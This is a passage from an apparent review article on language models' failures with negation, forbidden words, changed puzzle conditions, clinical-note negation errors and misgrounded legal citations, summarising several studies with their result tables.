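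This fits the view of Zhou and colleagues that a model can process a negation correctly internally and still answer wrongly. It also suggests that some of the errors they measured would disappear with further training. Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false in the fine-tuning data, which may be how the models learned this task. Fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem in general, since the instruction-trained models still answered "Madrid".

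### An odd question

The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of right answers and no obvious purpose. A person asked this might well assume the "not" was a mistake and answer "Madrid". That answer would count as wrong on this benchmark, though many people would call it helpful.

The quality checks didn't address this objection. A language model screened every question for grammar, clarity and the scope of the negation, and rejected 17 percent, but it was instructed not to reject questions for being unusual. Three of the researchers also checked a sample of 240 questions. They judged the questions without answering them, so there is no human repetition rate for comparison.

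The link with confidence also fits the typing-error explanation, since someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital has more reason to suspect a typing error than someone who is unsure. The internal measurements can't show which explanation is right either, because a model that had learned to treat an odd "not" as a mistake could show the same weakened correction.

The objection applies less to the prompts about amphibians and gases, which are closer to ordinary sentences. Base models failed on about half of those. A fairer version of the other test would give the "not" a purpose, such as by asking which of four listed cities is not a capital.

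### Denials in the text itself

Both studies put the "not" in the question or in the sentence the model had to complete. Two of the six benchmarks in the second study supply documents, but the negation is still in the question, as in "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" Neither study tested a denial inside a long document, such as "no history of diabetes" in a medical record.

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models one or three short statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The models had to decide whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. The events were invented, so stored knowledge couldn't help the models answer.

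| Model | Statement and claim about the same event | About different events | One relevant statement among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

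The last two models answered "true" to nearly everything, which may reflect trouble with the answer format as much as with negation. Gemma 3 12B made almost no errors here, although it repeated its original answer in about half of the "not the capital" cases. So a model can handle a denial in a short text well even if it often fails on a "not" in an odd question.

The internal process also looks different. Doan and colleagues propose that a model checks whether the statement and the claim describe the same event and have the same polarity. They tested this by inserting the internal values for "same event" and for matching or opposite polarity into prompts in which the events differed. Qwen3-8B then answered "true" or "false" as predicted in 92 to 99 percent of cases, but in under 3 percent when they inserted only one of the two values. This process does not require the model to come up with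 an alternative answer.

Performance fell on more natural sentences. Qwen3-8B was tested on 155 groups of four sentence pairs from an existing dataset, with each pair in a group using a different combination of affirmed and denied statements. It judged 80 percent of the pairs correctly but got all four right in only 55 percent of the groups. The proposed process also doesn't cover sentences such as "No one visited PlaceA", which rule out John's visit without mentioning John.

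Results from small open models may not apply to the strongest ones. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could apply a specified meaning of negation to a set of written rules. The best open-source model scored between 59 and 74 percent, depending on the meaning, while two frontier models scored 100 percent on the main set.

The most useful result for a stated fact such as "no history of diabetes" is that a negation can change a model's internal scores without changing its answer. This may be what happened in the diabetes summary. If the findings on confidence apply here, a model is most likely to ignore or contradict a denial when the rest of the input, or the model's stored knowledge, strongly suggests the opposite. This is a reasonable guess, but neither team tested it.

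Neither the repetition rates nor the success of ALiT carries over to records. ALiT teaches a model to replace the original answer with another one, but a faithful summary of the note doesn't need a substitute disease. It should usually keep the word "diabetes" with the "no" in front of it. Suppressing the denied concept more strongly could even make a model leave out the denial. A direct test would compare the logits of "diabetic" with and without the "No" as the note grows from one line to many pages.

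## Prohibitions and stated conditions that models break

A prohibition, such as "do not use the word Paris", states what the answer must not contain. Prohibitions are easier to test than denials in a record, which state that something isn't the case. A program can search each answer for the forbidden word, and a researcher can measure how likely the model is to write that word without the prohibition.

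### The pull of a forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Each of the 2,500 prompts has one obvious single-word answer. Some prompts are facts ("The capital of France is ..."), some are idioms ("Spill the ..."), and others are everyday knowledge or surreal sentences. The model had to answer with exactly one English word other than the obvious one. It answered each prompt 16 times, giving 40,000 answers.

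*Semantic pressure*, or P0, is the probability that the model's answer starts with the word when nothing forbids it. Rana adds up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", but leaves out longer words such as "Parisian". A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, describes how violations rise with pressure:

probability of a violation = sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P0))

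If P0 is 0.1, the exponent is about 2.67 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 14.5), or about 6 percent. If P0 is 0.9, the exponent is about 0.47 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 1.6), or about 39 percent. Without the ban, the model would give the second word about 90 percent of the time, so the ban does have a large effect. These are the measured rates:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
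|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The curve predicts averages much better than it predicts single prompts, which vary widely at every level of pressure.

The task also forces the model to either break the ban or give a wrong answer, because no other single word correctly names the capital of France. In a longer answer, it could write "the city on the Seine". Violations may therefore be less common in ordinary writing, which Rana didn't test.

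### Weak suppression in the last layers

For words with a pressure of at least 0.8, Rana compared prompts where the model's top answer obeyed the ban with prompts where it didn't. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 when the model obeyed and 0.19 when it didn't. Part of this difference follows from how the groups were defined, because a word with a very low probability can't be the top answer. But without the ban, the two groups looked almost the same inside the model, and with it they differed only in the last six of the model's 28 layers.

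Each layer has attention heads and a *feed-forward network*, which processes each token's numbers separately. In the last layer, the feed-forward network added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in the failures and 9.7 in the successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in the failures and 1.2 in the successes. The last layer left the word's logit about 3.2 higher in the failures, which would make the word about 24 times as likely relative to any other word if everything else were equal. Most of the difference came from the feed-forward network, whereas Zhou and colleagues traced some of their models' errors to late attention heads that promote the familiar answer.

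Naming a word to forbid it could also make the word more likely, an effect called *priming*. The ban raised the word's probability in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes, so priming probably contributes to some violations. Priming was typical of failures at low pressure, where the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average, but there were only 62 such failures. In another 40 percent of all failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the violation. In the remaining third, the ban barely changed the probability.

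The results did not support an explanation based on attention. The forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison, and Rana later reran all the experiments to correct this and several other errors.

To test whether the late layers carry the ban's effect, Rana replaced their activations with those from a run without the ban. This raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in the successes, as expected, but lowered it by up to 0.15 in the failures, so there the ban had been making the word more likely. However, the test sampled equal numbers of prompts from each level of pressure, so low-pressure failures, where priming is common, were overrepresented compared with the full set.

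### Ironic rebound

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of one anyway, an effect psychologists call *ironic rebound*. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in nine open models. Its dataset, ReboundBench, has about 5,000 prompts that give a topic, forbid a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of filler text. One prompt asks the model to write about a trip to Paris without mentioning the Eiffel Tower.

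The main measure is how much the forbidden word's log-probability, in bits, differs from its average after the longest filler texts. A value of 1 means the word is twice as likely as it is after those texts. Most models showed rebound soon after the ban. The rebound was strongest when the filler was about the same topic and weakest when it repeated the surrounding text. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed little or no rebound.

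This is weak evidence that the ban itself backfires. Mentioning a word can make it more likely for a while, so "do mention the Eiffel Tower" might produce the same pattern. Rana compares the ban with a prompt that never names the word. That is a better test of whether a ban is worse than no instruction, though it doesn't separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of the mention either. Mann and colleagues defined a score that uses a neutral prompt, but their main results rely on the other measure. They also state in their summary that rebound grows with longer filler, although the measure must average zero at the longest lengths. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, were not trained to follow instructions, so there was no particular reason to expect them to obey.

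The two studies also place the origin of the effect in different layers. Mann and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time and found that the heads that most strongly promoted the forbidden word were in layers 12 to 17, well before the layers Rana identified. The studies' models and measures differ too much to tell which account is more general.

### Judgments about prohibited actions

A prohibition can also concern an action. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store where he has just finished a job. The models agreed or disagreed with "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Disagreeing with the second statement counted as endorsing the robbery.

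By this count, four small open models endorsed the actions 24 percent of the time when the statement had "should" and 77 percent when it had "should not". The agreement rates behind these figures are easier to interpret:

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese commercial models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

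If a model always takes one side or the other, its rates of agreement with a statement and its negation should add up to about 100 percent. The small models agreed with each about a quarter of the time, so the "not" hardly affected their answers. They may have ignored it or tended to disagree with any proposal.

Ambiguous wording may also explain the result. The repairman's story ends by asking whether he should rob the store, and the prompt did not specify what "agree" and "disagree" referred to, so a model could write "disagree" to reject the robbery. On this dilemma, adding "not" raised the US commercial models' apparent endorsement from 40 to 98 percent. Confusion about the answer format seems a more likely cause than approval of theft.

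Human coding supports this doubt. Annotators read 198 responses, including 102 that the automatic count had treated as endorsements. They judged that 39 of those 102 were not endorsements, and in 25 of the 39 the model opposed the action. According to the human coding, support across all the models was 34 percent with "should" and 26 percent with "should not", so the apparent increase disappeared.

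Small models' endorsement of the robbery reached 100 percent with a longer wording, which said the repairman should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. Disagreement with that statement may reflect concern for the daughter rather than support for robbery.

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, asked each model directly whether it agreed with the decision and told it to think first. Some models still appeared to endorse actions 80 to 97 percent of the time when the wording was negated. The unclear question therefore can't explain all of the inconsistency, although the audit used the same counting rule. Letting models reason reduced the inconsistency in some cases but not all.

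In both studies, models judged what someone else should do. Elkins and Chun point out that their results don't show whether a model would disobey a prohibition addressed to it.

### Conditions lost from a long request

Models can also meet most of the conditions in a request but miss one. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) calls this *intent hallucination* and introduces FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 problems, to measure it. 5,000 of the problems test *omission*, where the model leaves out part of the request, by asking it to answer a factual question or write a story or poem that meets several conditions.

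The other 15,068 FaithQA problems test *misinterpretation*, which here means answering a request that the model has partly made up. Each problem needs several texts, and the researchers removed one. For example, a model is asked to explain how Article 1 contradicts Article 2 but supports Article 3, but Article 1 is missing. The right response is to point out the gap, but some models invented the article. This is closer to the "input hallucinations" in Anthropic's tests than to breaking a stated condition, so a single overall FaithQA score would be a poor measure of either failure.

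To calculate the *Constraint Score*, GPT-4o first splits the request into separate constraints and sorts them into three groups. Mandatory constraints concern the place, time, subject and action. Important ones concern qualifiers and quantities. Everything else is optional, including exclusions. Each group has its own weight, and GPT-4o marks every constraint as met or unmet:

Constraint Score = 10 × (weight of the constraints met) / (weight of all the constraints)

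One FaithQA question asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. Suppose the three mandatory constraints (European explorers, a voyage around the world and the date) have a weight of 3 each, the number of explorers has a weight of 2, and the exclusion has a weight of 1, for a total of 12. An answer that includes Francis Drake, who was born in England, but is otherwise correct would score 10 × 11/12, or about 9.2. Hao and colleagues treat 9 or more as strong adherence. With weights like these, breaking the exclusion lowers the score less than breaking any other constraint, even though models often break conditions of this kind.

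The share of perfect answers avoids this problem. These are the results for three of the seven models tested, all from 2024:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 49% | 37% | 57% |
| Stories | 38% | 34% | 29% |
| Poems | 40% | 60% | 51% |
| Rating a response, with one text missing | 9% | 29% | 7% |
| Relating articles, with one missing | 12% | 15% | 7% |
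| Summarizing articles, with one missing | 6% | 9% | 4% |

Hao and colleagues report 21 comparisons on the factual questions. Performance fell as conditions accumulated in 16 of them and rose in the other five, though the paper concludes that it consistently falls. Llama 3 70B, for example, improved on questions about culture, giving perfect answers to 48 percent of the easier ones and 66 percent of the harder ones.

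Many of the flawed answers to factual questions were true. For Llama 3 8B, the share was between 84 and 98 percent, depending on the topic and difficulty, so checking only the facts would miss most of the conditions it broke. For GPT-4o, it was between 30 and 64 percent. Fact-checking therefore seems to work better on the larger model, since more of GPT-4o's flawed answers contained a factual error that a checker could find. Hao and colleagues conclude from the same figures that it works less well on larger models.

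The models also tended to name famous people or things that didn't meet the conditions. Sometimes a model acknowledged that its answer might not fit and gave it anyway. This resembles the pull that Rana measured, although FaithQA doesn't record how likely each answer was without the conditions. Models also often wrote lines with the wrong number of words or the wrong final letter, but the researchers attribute these failures to the way models split text into tokens.

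The Constraint Score had a mean squared error of 0.50 against human scores for 1,000 responses, compared with 4.72 when a model simply rated each response from 1 to 10. But the comparison favored the Constraint Score, because the human graders had to calculate their scores from the same kind of constraint list.

### What general benchmarks leave out

Instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval and IFBench mostly use conditions that a program can check, like a word limit or a required keyword. IFBench uses less familiar conditions to test whether models have learned more than a few common types. A high score is good evidence that a model can meet formal requirements, but not that it will report a document's facts correctly.

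An average score can also hide the effect of semantic pressure, the pull of an expected answer. Measuring that effect takes a paired test. In Rana's test, the same kind of ban failed about eight times as often at high pressure as at low pressure. A benchmark that mainly forbids words the model was unlikely to use anyway would make the same model look far better at following bans.

### Familiar puzzles with one changed condition

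A well-known puzzle has a strongly expected answer, and a small edit can make that answer wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 such puzzles and made each one trivial by changing as little text as possible. They call the results *unpuzzles*. Here is one of them, slightly reworded:

> An island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can all the chameleons end up the same color?

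The chameleons can all become the same color. If each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, both turn maroon, which makes all 47 maroon. In the original puzzle, which has 13 purple chameleons instead of 15, the answer is no. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero, so their difference must be zero. The original differences are 2, 2 and 4, and changes of 3 can't bring any of them to zero.

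OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes" to the altered puzzle, but it adapted the argument about remainders from the original and never noticed that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up. Other answers were wrong as well as overcomplicated:

| Model | Original puzzles correct | Altered puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
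| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

For 31 of the 97 altered puzzles, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with a solution that almost exactly matched the original one.

The researchers also tested whether the models could handle the simpler logic in an unfamiliar setting. They changed the story in 64 of the altered puzzles, for instance by replacing the chameleons with fans of three football teams. Every model solved more puzzles this way, with GPT-4o rising from 33 to 52 percent and o3 from 75 to 80 percent, so resemblance to the famous puzzle had caused some of the errors. It can't have caused all of them, because GPT-4o still missed almost half.

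### Newer models and human solvers

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it.

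| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and the best overall score, 91 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. The models answered without extended reasoning, so these scores don't show the best they can do.

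People asked "How is this possible?" about an ordinary trip usually gave the plain answer, even though the question could suggest a trick. The researchers also accepted unexpected answers that made logical sense.

The best evidence that memorization is partly to blame comes from a separate test, in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

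In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on altered puzzles and medical ethics cases, running each question ten times. They report, in a passage quoted by the news site Mind Matters (2025), that the models often gave the "expected" answer instead of adapting to the details of the case.

### Reasoning that returns to the familiar problem

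A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice a changed condition, but also more chances to find reasons to ignore it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems, 84 from mathematics and 80 based on well-known puzzles. In the classic rabbit puzzle, each pair of rabbits keeps producing new pairs, and the total follows the Fibonacci sequence. The altered version makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. One reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and answered with the Fibonacci sequence.

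The researchers describe three ways models fail to apply a stated condition. A model may keep reinterpreting the condition until it fits the familiar problem, treat it as a typo, or attend to only part of the instructions. In one case, a model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving disks, but treated that statement as a mistake.

Four of the models could run with or without long reasoning. These are their scores on the altered puzzles:

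| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

According to a model judge, early reasoning also reflected the stated conditions in 96 percent of Qwen3-32B's attempts with long reasoning, but only 38 percent of those attempts ended in the right answer. So when the model departed from a condition, its earlier reasoning had usually reflected that condition.

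Suspecting an error can be sensible when a problem is unusual, such as a puzzle about infertile rabbits. Jang and colleagues therefore added a note telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. On altered problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, three versions of the note raised Qwen3-32B's score from 30 percent to between 36 and 43 percent. The model scored about 73 percent on the original problems, so doubts about the wording explained at most part of the gap. Cutting the reasoning short raised the score on the altered problems to 51 percent but lowered the score on the originals to 29 percent.

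Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than most others on altered puzzles, which seems to conflict with these results. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning. Switching reasoning on and off in one model is a cleaner comparison, although Jang's 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect the scores.

### Broken instructions and misreported facts

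A user who forbids a word can see at once when the answer contains it, but someone reading a summary may never have seen the source and so may not notice when the summary contradicts it. These contradictions are also harder to check for, because a simple word search can't show that a summary has reversed "no history of diabetes".

In altered puzzles, a model that misreports a stated fact can also break a stated condition. The rabbits' infertility, for example, is both a fact in the input and a condition that any correct solution must meet. A model that changes "permanently" to "temporarily" misreports the fact and therefore gets the wrong answer.

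Both errors can begin with an answer that would be likely without the condition. The question makes "Paris" likely, the rabbits make the Fibonacci sequence likely, and the metformin makes "diabetic" likely. To prevent the error, the condition has to make that answer less likely than another. Rana's results show this most directly, but only for one small model and one-word answers. The clinical equivalent of P0 would be the probability that the model writes "diabetic" when the note doesn't mention diabetes.

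## Medicine and law: contradicting the record versus inventing facts

If a model misreports a medical note or a court judgment, anyone can catch the error by opening that document. If it invents a fact, the document can't settle the matter, and the checker needs outside knowledge, such as a drug reference or an index of court decisions. Both errors occur in medicine and in law:

| | Contradicts a document in the input | Invents a fact |
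|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The note reads "no fever", but the summary lists fever as a symptom. | The summary warns of a dangerous interaction between metformin and paracetamol, which doesn't exist. |
| Law | The answer cites *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) as upholding *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), which *Payne* overruled. | The answer cites *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case that never existed. |
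| Where to look | The note, or the opinion in *Payne* | A drug reference, or a search of court decisions |

A checker can use the record to see that an invented fact, such as the warning about paracetamol, didn't come from the note, but not to see whether it is correct. Some invented facts can't be checked in a reference work either. If a summary adds a family history of heart disease, the checker has to ask the patient or find another record.

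The legal example is an override only if the model's input included the opinion in *Payne*. A chatbot that answers from stored knowledge has no document to contradict, so the same sentence would be an ordinary factual error. Lawyers have to correct the error either way, but only an override shows that the model misread the opinion.

### What doctors found in 450 clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with GPT-4, each using 25 transcripts of medical consultations and a different prompt or procedure. Two doctors compared every sentence of the resulting 450 notes with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47 percent) contained a hallucination. The doctors rated 84 of these (44 percent) as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

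Of the 191 sentences, 82 were fabrications with no basis in the transcript, and 56 (about 30 percent) were negation errors, which reversed a clinically relevant fact. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that the transcript didn't support. Asgari and colleagues considered the negation errors the most worrying. There was about one for every eight notes, and most were in the treatment plan section. A reader without the transcript might not know which version to believe.

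The model also left out sentences that the doctors considered relevant enough to include, which made up 3.45 percent of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the 1.47 percent, which is a share of the sentences in the notes. On average, the model omitted 3.8 relevant sentences per note and wrote 0.4 hallucinated ones. Only 16.7 percent of the omissions were major, but those 286 omissions were over three times the number of major hallucinations.

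These totals combine results from different methods. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This procedure produced 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences. In another, clinicians wrote the notes, which contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

The prompt also mattered. One revision had instructions to include all important negations, such as the absence of fever, and to mark a problem's status as unknown if it wasn't in the transcript. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. But the revision changed several other instructions too, and the drop in hallucinations could easily be chance. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from the company's own product.

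A rating of "major" means only that harm is possible. Williams and colleagues found that individual errors in emergency department summaries had a low potential for harm on average. Intensive care doctors reached a similar view in *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*. One GPT-4 summary stated that a patient was not to have a central line, a tube placed in a large vein, although the patient already had one. The doctors counted this among four hallucinations of minor clinical significance.

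Some errors have no obvious connection with stored knowledge. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from an artery in the brain. About 45 percent of the hallucinations involved the side of the blood vessel, and one summary described a successful operation as unsuccessful. Whether a particular patient's clot was on the left or the right can be learned only from the report, not from medical knowledge.

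### From "no helmet" to "no fracture"

A simpler test is to ask a model to sort notes by whether they affirm or deny one fact. Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status Among Patients*, gave ChatGPT 54,569 notes from US emergency departments about injuries on bicycles, scooters and similar devices. They asked whether each patient had worn a helmet and compared the answers with those of a text search that used a long list of phrases. These are the results of a short prompt in November 2023:

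| Text search | Number of notes | ChatGPT: helmet | ChatGPT: no helmet | ChatGPT: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet | 5,082 | 5,081 | 0 | 1 |
| No helmet | 5,980 | 4,072 | 1,908 | 0 |
| Unknown | 43,507 | 995 | 0 | 42,512 |

ChatGPT agreed with the search on 91 percent of all notes, but it reported helmet use in 68 percent of the notes stating that no helmet was worn. The phrases it misread included "unhelmeted", "w/o helmet" and "not wearing helmet". Overall agreement was high only because most notes didn't mention a helmet.

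A longer prompt that listed all the search phrases corrected every reversal. The team then reran this prompt on four other days. But on three of them, ChatGPT classified about 2,900 of the "no helmet" notes as "helmet".

This study may reveal little about how a model reads a denial. The team uploaded the notes as one data file, which was far too long for GPT-4 to read at once, so ChatGPT probably wrote a program to search it. A program that searches for "helmet" will also find it inside "unhelmeted", which would explain why the three bad runs gave identical totals. The users still got wrong data, but the errors may have come from the program's search rather than from the model misunderstanding "not".

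Current models do much better on a similar task. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. Software there highlights words such as "fracture" and "dissection" or pages a doctor when they appear, so a report of "no evidence of dissection" can set off a false alarm. The models had to find the text that ruled something out. The paper measures performance with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects.

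| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Small models trained on 4,200 labeled reports | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat, with ten examples | 0.974 |
| Gemma 4, with ten examples | 0.957 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, with ten examples | 0.950 |

If a model's two kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.974 means it misses about 26 of every 1,000 cases. The best small model misses about 15. BERT, one of the small models, had done badly in the early tests of negation, but training on labeled examples made it better at this task than a far larger general model.

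The comparison favors the small models somewhat, because their training and test reports came from the same hospitals and sometimes from the same patients. The labels also suit the alarm system better than they suit general reading. For example, they treat a finding that a blurred scan could not rule out in much the same way as one the radiologist denied. A model that can mark "no fracture" correctly might still write "fracture" in a summary, but this study didn't test that.

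### How much the record changes the answer

A summary can match a record even if the model made little use of it. Patients with the same disease have a lot in common, so a model that describes a typical patient will often be right. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, propose a paired test to detect this. They give a model the same prompt with and without the patient's evidence and compare the amount of unsupported content. The index is the share of this content that disappears when the model gets the evidence. As a formula, this would be:

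index = (unsupported rate without the record − unsupported rate with it) / unsupported rate without it

Suppose 80 percent of one model's claims are unsupported when it has no record and 8 percent when it has one. Its index is (80 − 8) / 80, or 0.90. For another model, the rates are 12 percent and 8 percent, so its index is (12 − 8) / 12, or about 0.33. Both models would score 92 percent supported on an ordinary test, which always supplies the record.

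The second model's low index could mean that it described a typical patient both times, which would be dangerous for anyone unusual, such as a woman who takes metformin but isn't diabetic. It could also mean that the model declined to describe a patient it knew nothing about, which is the right response. To tell which happened, Gonehal and colleagues also measure how much the two outputs overlap in meaning. The overlap was only 3.2 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, so they attribute its low index to refusals.

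The team tested four of the smaller OpenAI and Google models on 119 lung cancer cases. The index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984, while the share of claims that were supported when the models had the record ranged only from 81.9 to 93.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share and Gemini 3 Flash the lowest, but the two ranked in the opposite order on the index. Without the record, Gemini 3 Flash made unsupported claims in 91.5 percent of cases, compared with 64.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

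When given the record, Gemini 3 Flash still had about 18 percent unsupported claims, against 7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the researchers go too far in describing this as a reversal of the safety ranking. A clinic that always supplies the record has good reason to prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The index is more useful for finding models that repeat what is typical than for ranking them by safety. It also counts all unsupported claims alike, so it doesn't separate those that contradict the record from those that only add to it.

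### Fabricated cases and misgrounded ones

Lawyers distinguish a *fabricated* citation, which names a case that doesn't exist, from a *misgrounded* one. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) describes misgrounding as using real case law to support an invented holding. A search for the case name will expose a fabricated citation, but someone has to read the decision to catch a misgrounded one.

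The best-known court case about AI citations, *Mata v. Avianca*, involved both contradicting the record and inventing facts. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing they had prepared with ChatGPT. Legal researcher Charlotin's database of court decisions about such filings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated items of case law, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation in this case. When the court asked about the missing cases, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Comparing a claim with its source therefore works only if the source did not come from the model.

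Legal research tools reduce the risk of fabrication by retrieving real decisions and adding them to the model's input. But the model can still misstate a retrieved decision, which is an override. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of such tools at 17 to 33 percent. That range doesn't separate fabricated citations from misgrounded ones. It also quotes new court rules that require filings to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", a requirement that covers both kinds of error.

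Charlotin's database grew from an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The quarterly numbers are now falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

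Some of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. The four quarters total 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from before 2026, over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025. Charlotin has apparently kept adding older cases, so the counts for recent quarters may grow as well. The database also covers only cases in which a court addressed the problem, and courts can notice a nonexistent case more easily than a misread one, so it is a poor guide to how often models misstate real decisions. It also doesn't record whether the model had the decision in its input.

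### When an opinion states that it overrules a case

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, did test models with the decision in the input. A court overrules a precedent when it declares that courts should no longer follow it. The team used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority had explicitly overruled the earlier decision. They gave five models the full text of the later case, typically about 17,600 words, and set three tasks:

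- Name the case or cases that this one overruled.
- Answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The right answer is always "true".
- Answer the same question with the two cases swapped. The right answer is always "false", because a decision can't overrule a later one.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the swapped version |
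|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

A model can answer the swapped question from the dates alone, but the question does show that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro weren't answering "true" to everything.

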